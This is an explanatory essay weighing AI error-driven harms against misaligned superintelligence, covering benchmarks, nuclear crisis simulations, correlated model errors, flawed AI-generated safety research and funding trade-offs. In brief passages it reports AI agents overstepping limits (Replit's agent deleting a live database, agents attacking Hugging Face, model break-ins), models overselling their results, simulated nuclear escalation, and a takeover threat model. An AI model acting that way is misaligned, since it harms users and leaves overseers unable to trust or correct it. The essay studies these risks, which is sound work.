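ShellBench, a test launched in November 2026, gives agents chores such as reconciling expenses and replying to long email threads. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5% of them. Across all 12 models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. Some of the files contained planted malicious instructions, so that figure includes failures caused by attacks as well as ordinary errors. Neither test shows a trend, and agents from 2024 might have done far worse on both.

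### Why fewer errors per task can mean more harm

Errors per task matter less to the public than the total damage, which also depends on how people use the models:

total harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average damage

Here is an invented example in which the error rate falls to a tenth while the other three numbers rise.

| | Now | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks per day | 1 million | 20 million |
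| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of errors nobody catches | 10% | 50% |
| Average damage per uncaught error | $100 | $500 |
| Total harm per day | $200,000 | $10 million |

The later model is ten times as reliable but causes 50 times as much damage. This is partly because people use it for more tasks, but the harm per task also rises, from 20 to 50 cents, because they check its output less and trust it with more important work.

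There are reasons to expect both changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. If a company removes that review, every error takes effect. They conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person. Checking also becomes tedious as errors become rare. People who read carefully when one document in ten contains a mistake will probably read less carefully when it is one in a thousand.

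Damage per error can rise as models improve, because more reliable models can seem worth using for tasks where mistakes do more harm. Suppose a model saves a company $5 per task, and the company uses it whenever the expected loss from mistakes is less than that. If the error rate is 1%, the company will accept tasks where a mistake costs up to $500. At 0.1%, the limit rises to $5,000. The expected loss at the limit is still $5, but mistakes there are a tenth as frequent and ten times as damaging. Better models could therefore replace frequent small accidents with rare large ones, which are harder to learn from and to insure against.

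The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use has the same structure, since it multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity. An agent that breaks rules in 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 gets the same score as one that breaks them in 2% of tasks with an average severity of 1, though the two agents might need very different precautions.

People could still be better off with the later model in the table. If people used to do its 20 million daily tasks, and their mistakes cost an average of $1 per task, those mistakes cost $20 million a day, and the model has halved that. A growing total of AI errors is therefore a reason to give the first view's concerns more weight only where models add new risks or do worse than whatever they replace. Human error rates are often unknown, so it can be hard to tell where models do worse.

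### What the next few generations could show

Testers have to keep asking the same questions to see a trend. Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models get wrong. These questions are useful for finding new weaknesses, but a test that kept replacing solved questions with unsolved ones would show failures indefinitely, however rare they became in ordinary use. The 432 prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* that Google keeps private are better for measuring a trend because developers can't train on them.

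The view that errors in critical uses are the nearer danger would be strongest if accuracy kept rising, consistency and sensitivity to rewording stayed the same, and organisations dropped human checks anyway. It would weaken if family pass^4 on the private prompts reached 99% or more and models performed equally well in hospitals and other workplaces, but a high score on counting mugs would not be enough.

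The hot mess view depends less on how many errors models make than on how much those errors vary between runs. It would gain support if the largest models' remaining failures on long tasks became less consistent, so that repeating a failed run usually succeeded. The comparison would have to use tasks that all the models can at least sometimes solve, because a model that has just begun to solve a task could also seem more erratic than one that always fails it. If the remaining failures were the same on every run, Hägele and colleagues' forecast of industrial accidents would look less convincing, at least in its original form.

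People who consider superintelligence the main risk should expect the length of tasks that models complete 99% of the time to grow about as quickly as the length of those they complete half the time. That would remove one of the main obstacles to AI doing long research projects alone. Slower progress would push back their predicted dates but would not refute their view, since Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how long unreliability will last. Their fears about misalignment would remain unconfirmed even if progress were fast, because a reliable system might also be obedient.

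If many errors are already misalignment, some kinds of error should shrink much more slowly than others. Suppose agents now give 100 wrong reports about their work, of which 60 make it look better than it is and 40 make it look worse. If a later generation gave only 20 wrong reports but 19 of them made the work look better, ordinary mistakes would have nearly vanished, while the bias towards apparent success would be much clearer. This pattern would be the strongest evidence for this view if it appeared in work that graders cannot check quickly, because training is least able to correct the bias there.

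## Can errors without a goal add up to a catastrophe?

Errors can cost a great deal of money without ever causing a catastrophe. If AI agents issue a million wrong refunds, the losses add up, but nobody dies and the airlines can correct the mistakes one by one. To kill millions of people or bring down a society, an error has to meet three conditions:

- The system that makes it has access to something dangerous, such as weapons, a power grid or the design of a more powerful AI.
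- The safeguards miss it.
- The harm spreads faster than people can stop it, or happens all at once.

Replit's coding agent had access to a live database and nothing stopped it from deleting the data, but the damage stayed within one business and Replit could undo it.

The speed of the response can matter more than the size of the original mistake. Suppose a faulty instruction reaches 100 computers and the number then doubles every 10 minutes. After t minutes, the number of computers affected is

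100 × 2^(t/10)

That comes to 800 if engineers stop the fault after half an hour, but about 26 million if they need three hours.

Military decisions, widely shared software and AI safety research are three areas where all the conditions might hold at once.

### Military and nuclear decisions

Simple mistakes have set off nuclear alarms. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket turned out to be harmless. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) mentions near misses like this as a reason for caution about taking military advice from AI.

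They gave five models, all now long out of date, a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the American president should do. The models could answer freely instead of choosing from a list. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and used a language model to compare the meaning of every pair:

inconsistency = 1 − similarity

Two identical texts score 0 and two unrelated ones score about 1. In trials on ordinary questions, swapping words for synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers therefore took 0.25 as the point at which two answers differed in meaning.

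All five models' answers to the crisis differed by more than that. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the variation without removing it. Rewording the prompt also changed the advice, even with sampling switched off, but less than sampling at a temperature of 1 did.

Two answers can get a high inconsistency score even when both advise restraint. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The second recommended a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline between the two governments and $200 million for automated ship defences. The models also became more consistent after an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, perhaps because there were fewer sensible ways to respond. So although the experiment is good evidence that the advice varied, it does little to show that the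 variation was dangerous.

#### Payne's nuclear simulations

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found behavior more like strategy than random error. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

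| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear alerts and posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* wrongly reported this as the share of games in which the models launched nuclear strikes, though the actual figures for tactical weapons are still alarming.

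Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. This is goal-directed behaviour, although the goal was part of the role Payne assigned.

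Random error contributed to the worst outcomes. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced the action a model had chosen with a more aggressive one, and the model's opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned each into total war. (Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately.) Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and most of those games did not end in all-out war. Accidents did the most damage when a model had already escalated so far that a single one could cause total war.

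The models also mispredicted each other's actions. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a threat, and GPT-5.2 then destroyed it. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be. These are ordinary forecasting errors, and because they are biased in one direction, asking the same model several times would not remove them.

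There were only 21 games, and each had a winner. A model may be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a game than to recommend them to a real government. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

#### Military use in 2026

Armed forces already use language models in operations. Computer Weekly reports that most parts of the US military use Claude every day with Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. It says this combination made the American attacks on Iran possible, and that US forces also used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has said it will not allow its models to run fully autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that any country has given a language model authority over nuclear weapons,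 and Payne thinks AI is more likely to influence the choice of targets, judgements about escalation and communication in a crisis.

The greater danger for now may be that people check the advice less carefully. Military sources told the *Washington Post* that AI had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Pressure can also lead people to drop checks. According to two sources, the Israeli army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm each prediction from Lavender, a target-selection system that is not a language model, but dropped the rule at the start of the war in Gaza.

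Suppose an AI adviser makes a disastrous recommendation 1% of the time and commanders consult it 50 times during a crisis. If m is the share of disastrous recommendations that they fail to reject, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × m)^50

This probability is about 2.5% if commanders miss one bad recommendation in 20, but 22% if they are so rushed that they miss half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers have shown that models can give unstable or aggressive advice in simulations, and armed forces do use models. It is still conjecture that such advice could get past commanders and start a nuclear war.

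### Shared errors in software and infrastructure

Redundant checks protect a system much less when they share errors. Suppose five AI systems inspect every change to the software that runs a power grid, and each misses 10% of the dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

Suppose a tenth of each system's misses are faults that all five miss, perhaps because the systems learned from the same texts. Since each system misses 10% of dangerous faults, about 1% of dangerous faults get past every check. That is about a thousand times the rate we would expect if the systems' misses were independent.

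In general, if each of n checks has a miss rate of m, and a share c of those misses is common to all of them, the chance that every check fails is

cm + (1 − cm) × [(m − cm) / (1 − cm)]^n

Adding checks shrinks only the second part of the formula, as the table shows for checks that each miss 10% of faults.

| Share of misses common to all checks | All five fail | All ten fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
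| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

#### How alike the errors are

Different models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from badly written questions or errors in the answer key, which would affect every good model in the same way.

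Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they did so on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity would be 0.5. The researchers' version of this measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give those answers.

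Newer studies suggest the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human raters on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

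effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

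Language models apparently share mistakes more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Replacing a varied group of human experts with several AI systems could therefore make errors more alike, even if every system is more accurate than any of the experts.

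#### Programs that vote

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

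Having three programs vote on each answer still helped, reducing average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting worked very well against faults that only one of the three programs had, but it could not help where two had made the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. The failures were even more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. This is worrying for infrastructure because accidents often happen under unusual conditions, when engineers most need the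 checks not to fail together.

None of these experiments involved a real power grid or bank. The closest real example is that models from several companies invent some of the same package names, though attackers have hardly used these names so far.

#### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November 2026 made many people wonder whether something like this had begun. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes inaccessible email, banking delays and a communications failure that grounded aircraft for hours. According to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), the website Downdetector logged 6.4 million outage reports in the United States in one week.

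The known causes are more ordinary. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that workers were replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas when the network flooded with data and overwhelmed an older system. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that these were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. Downdetector's head of research called the timing "a bit of a coincidence" and said outages were becoming less common.

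No evidence ties the outages to an AI system's mistake. AI may have contributed indirectly, because it has made software flaws much easier to find and organisations are hurrying to repair them. Senator Mark Warner blamed this rush. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the detection of flaws had improved dramatically but repairs had not kept up. If he is right, the AI worked properly and people made the mistakes. But the explanations are incomplete, as Vasant Dhar, also at New York University, complained.

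The outages show that a small technical change can quickly affect a whole country when systems are as tightly coupled as those Perrow described, and that engineers can usually restore service within hours or days. A shared AI error could kill millions of people only if it were much harder to find or undo. It might, for example, damage equipment that takes months to replace, or disable the systems engineers need for the repair. Researchers have shown that models share errors, but a catastrophe of this kind remains conjecture.

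### Convincing but wrong safety research

AI companies increasingly use models to do research, and they may come to rely on them to work out how to make a more powerful successor safe. The alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in 2025 about the danger that this work will be "slop", meaning work that looks good but is wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks its models for a way to ensure that their successor has the right goals.
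2. The models produce a convincing method with a subtle flaw.
3. Reviewers miss the flaw, because nobody has solved the problem before and there is no known answer to compare it with.
4. The developer trusts the successor, which turns out to be misaligned.

The models doing the research could cause this without planning to. It would be enough if training had rewarded work that impressed graders, as Redwood Research suspects happened with Claude models that oversold their results.

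More persuasive writing can make a review much less informative. Suppose 20% of the proposed safety methods really work, and reviewers accept 90% of these and 10% of the flawed ones. The chance that an accepted method works is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If models learn to make flawed methods so convincing that reviewers accept 60% of them, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

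The reviewers might feel just as confident as before.

AI reviewers may not help much if they share the researchers' blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging answers tends to mark a wrong one as right when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues give an example in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges in their study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. These judges are now old and were marking exam questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models reviewing research.

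Some people doubt that developers would make such a mistake, because they could test a safety method on weaker models first. These tests would expose many bad methods, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a method could pass them and fail only in a system able to defeat its developers.

A stronger objection is that if models can't do good safety research, they may also be unable to design a dangerous successor, since both require original ideas and careful reasoning. But developers can measure a new model's ability with tests that have clear answers, and they have no comparable test of whether its goals will stay safe once it is more powerful than they are. Errors in capabilities research would therefore show up sooner, and models might get good at it before they get good at safety research. METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks without clear answers partly supports this reply.

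Better models could also help find the flaws. For instance, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, which would remove one kind of error. It cannot check whether the proof's assumptions hold for a real neural network, so people would still have to judge those assumptions, which are the hardest part to verify.

Nobody has reported a case in which flawed AI research led a developer to trust a dangerous system. There is evidence that models sometimes overstate their work and that AI judges can make the same mistakes as the models they judge. The rest is a prediction about future developers and models, and it depends on the successor being misaligned. An error without a goal would remove the protection against that successor, which would then do the final damage in pursuit of its own goal. People who mainly fear superintelligence therefore have as much reason to worry about this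 scenario as people who mainly fear errors.

### From disaster to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that are often treated as one. Extinction means no people are left alive. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future.

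A disaster that starts with AI reaches one of these outcomes only if it has serious effects in the real world, spreads widely, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation, and then prevents recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of these stages needs its own evidence. Showing that a faulty model could black out a continent, for example, does not show that the survivors could never restore the power.

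They do not estimate how likely any of this is. For illustration, suppose a widespread disaster has a 10% chance of defeating attempts to stop it, then a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation, and then a 10% chance of preventing recovery. The chance of a permanent outcome would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

But these stages can have a common cause, just as several checks can miss the same error. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. If a disaster destroyed electricity and communications everywhere, it would be harder both to stop the damage and to rebuild, so each stage would be more likely once the previous one had happened.

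Nuclear war is the most obvious way for an error without a goal to kill hundreds of millions of people. Anyone arguing that it would cause extinction would have to explain why nobody could survive, given that people live on every continent and in very different conditions. A failure of shared software would normally be easier to recover from, because the faulty system would not resist repairs. It could still contribute to a permanent collapse if it struck a society weakened by many earlier harms, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. Flawed safety research is most directly connected to a permanent outcome, because it could allow the creation of a misaligned superintelligence, which could prevent people from recovering.

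People could become disempowered without a disaster, by gradually handing over so many decisions to AI that they lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the means to replace them. Frequent errors might even slow the handover, because each visible failure gives people a reason to keep control. Systems that are nearly always right, and whose rare mistakes are hard to notice, would give them less reason to do so.

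## Does attention to one danger come at the expense of the other?

People who mainly fear errors and people who mainly fear superintelligence would have little reason to argue about priorities if work on one danger took nothing away from work on the other. They often say the two dangers compete for attention, which can mean public concern, money and staff, or lawmakers' time. A person can worry about both dangers at once. A foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, though its donors may give it more money. A legislature can add very little time to its calendar. Because these limits differ, we can learn little about one kind of attention from evidence about another.

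### The distraction argument

In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that talk of the end of humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and that this suits technology companies. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, said the same year that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention.

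The argument is most convincing when applied to politics. Legislatures pass few laws on any technology. If officials imagine the danger as a future machine that escapes, they will probably write rules for only the few most powerful models. Those rules would not cover a system like MiDAS, which was not powerful but falsely accused people of benefit fraud. Companies lose little by supporting such rules, because the rules mostly concern products that do not exist yet, and the warnings also advertise how powerful those products will be. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, complains in *Big AI to humanity* that scenarios about rogue AI mostly express fear and don't point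 to realistic changes in policy.

However, calling warnings about extinction a "distraction" assumes that the attention would be better spent elsewhere, which is part of what has to be shown. A lifeguard who leaves someone with a grazed knee to reach a drowning swimmer is not distracted. Evidence could show whether the warnings divert attention, but how bad that would be depends on how likely extinction is. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* has the same problem when it contrasts "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks", because people who think extinction is likely would call it an actual risk.

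Dismissing AI can also divert attention. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left mocks and ignores AI, and so has little say over a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

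Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, the researchers asked how capable AI was of causing each. They later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

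The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings for immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
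| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look true by luck even if all were false.

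Only one of the seven effects is a decrease, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. The experiments therefore give little support to the distraction argument, but the two results on impact conflict, so the test is worth repeating.

The paper also reports that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants considered immediate harms more likely but rated the impact of the two about equally. Some participants may not have taken the scale literally, since a threat to humanity's survival should rate higher than biased decisions or lost jobs.

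These experiments can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant can rate both dangers a nine, but a funder with $10 million has to divide it between them. The participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, which may have a different effect from years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

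News coverage is harder to assess, because editors have limited space and decide what the public reads about. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after extinction risk became a major news topic in the spring of 2023 than before, but growing interest in AI generally could explain that. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The grants could shift coverage towards the movement's concerns, but could also pay for reporting that nobody would otherwise have done.

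### Money and staff

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder (formerly called Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The figures for the 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although the bulletin leaves out two funders' 2025 totals and counts some money twice.

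Funders also support other AI work. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million for community-led projects on education, work and the arts. This is a single call for proposals, so comparing it with Coefficient Giving's billion would be unfair. The comparison would also be of little use in assessing the distraction argument, which depends on where the safety money would otherwise have gone.

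Coefficient Giving also funds causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so an extra AI safety grant seems more likely to replace a malaria grant than one for studying faulty hospital software. Even that trade-off may not be happening yet, because Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year. Funding for work on present harms did not collapse when extinction became a popular topic. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

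The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that a possible $40 billion a year in new money depends on two listings. A movement that expects its income to rise with the value of AI companies has a financial reason not to slow them down. Some funders try to guard against this. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates the shares it gets from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

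If the two concerns compete anywhere outside politics, it is probably for the small number of people who could work on either. An engineer who spends a year looking for hidden misalignment can't spend that year testing a tool that calculates drug doses. People are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to do them. It is also encouraging the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to attract the best candidates.

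### Lawmakers' time

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after the first wave of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of powerful models. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

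Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument, but when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had proved wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because campaigners on each side had benefited from the other's work since the 2023 order. Some people who mainly fear extinction think disputes over bias have hurt their cause by making some politicians hostile to anything called "safety".

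This is the weakest of the three bodies of evidence. One order and one summit show that lawmakers can consider both dangers, but they don't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Comparing priorities at the margin

A funder deciding where to put its next $10 million does not need to know which danger is worse overall. It needs to know how much good the extra money would do in each place. For small increases, one can estimate this as

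deaths prevented = size of the harm × probability × (extra effort / existing effort) × r

where r is the percentage by which the probability falls when effort rises by 1%. Dividing by existing effort reflects the fact that people usually do the most useful work first.

Here is an example with invented inputs. The sizes and probabilities are those used earlier to compare an accident caused by model errors with a misaligned superintelligence. The $2 billion is close to Manifund's total for 2026.

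| | Accident from model errors | Misaligned superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Probability | 10% | 1% |
| Existing effort per year | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| Fall in probability per 1% more effort (r) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Preventing the accident is the better use of the money here, even though superintelligence causes 80 times as many expected deaths. But this ranking is sensitive to the assumptions. It reverses if r for superintelligence is above 0.025%, if the probability of that disaster is above 2.5%, or if people already spend less than $800 million a year on preventing it. If we used the 2025 total of about $570 million instead of $2 billion, preventing the superintelligence disaster would be the better use of the money, with about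 14,000 deaths prevented.

In practice, r is probably the most important input, because nobody has good data on it. Serious estimates of the probability also vary widely. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would raise the superintelligence result to over 40,000.

The ranking can also reverse depending on what counts as existing effort. AI companies spend heavily on reducing errors because customers demand it. If that work brought the existing effort against accidents to $2 billion, an extra $10 million would prevent only 500 deaths. People who put superintelligence first can therefore argue that customer demand already funds work on reliability. Their opponents can reply that it funds fixes for errors that customers notice, and much less independent checking of hospital or military systems.

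The calculation also shows that the best use of the next grant can differ from the best split of the whole budget. Each extra dollar spent on accident prevention does less than the one before. In this example, an extra dollar does equal good in either cause once spending on accident prevention reaches $250 million, and after that the best split is $8 for superintelligence for every $1 for accident prevention. Someone could therefore believe that superintelligence deserves eight times as much money and still give the next $10 million to accident prevention.

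### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures are useful whichever danger is greater, so people can support them without agreeing on any of those inputs:

- Incident reporting. Investigators often can't tell at first whether a failure was an error or misalignment, as Anthropic found when it changed its account of its models' break-ins. A single reporting system can collect both.
- Reliability thresholds before critical use. A rule that keeps an error-prone model away from a power grid also keeps a misaligned one away, at least until it passes the test.
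- Outside testing. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly pays for work on existential risk, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between rival AI companies.
- The ability to shut systems off and recover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes a project to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks that use AI. A hospital that can work for a week without its network is also better prepared for a faulty update.

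Making models more reliable reduces their ordinary failures but may increase the risk of an AI takeover. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably currently protects people from a takeover. Training that helps an agent finish a long job without a mistake would also help it carry out a long plan to seize power. Testing reliability and keeping weak systems out of critical work, by contrast, help with both dangers.

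Slowing down AI development would give people more time to prepare for superintelligence, but it might also delay models that make fewer medical errors. People who focus on different dangers can also disagree about whether developers should publish model weights. Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use models with published weights, because it wants communities to shape the technology themselves. Someone who fears superintelligence may want developers to keep the most capable models' weights secret, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

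### Institutional reform and resilience

Narayanan has since co-founded a research organisation, STABL, that tries to avoid choosing between the two camps. In the November 2026 essay announcing it, Kapoor and colleagues plot views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits.

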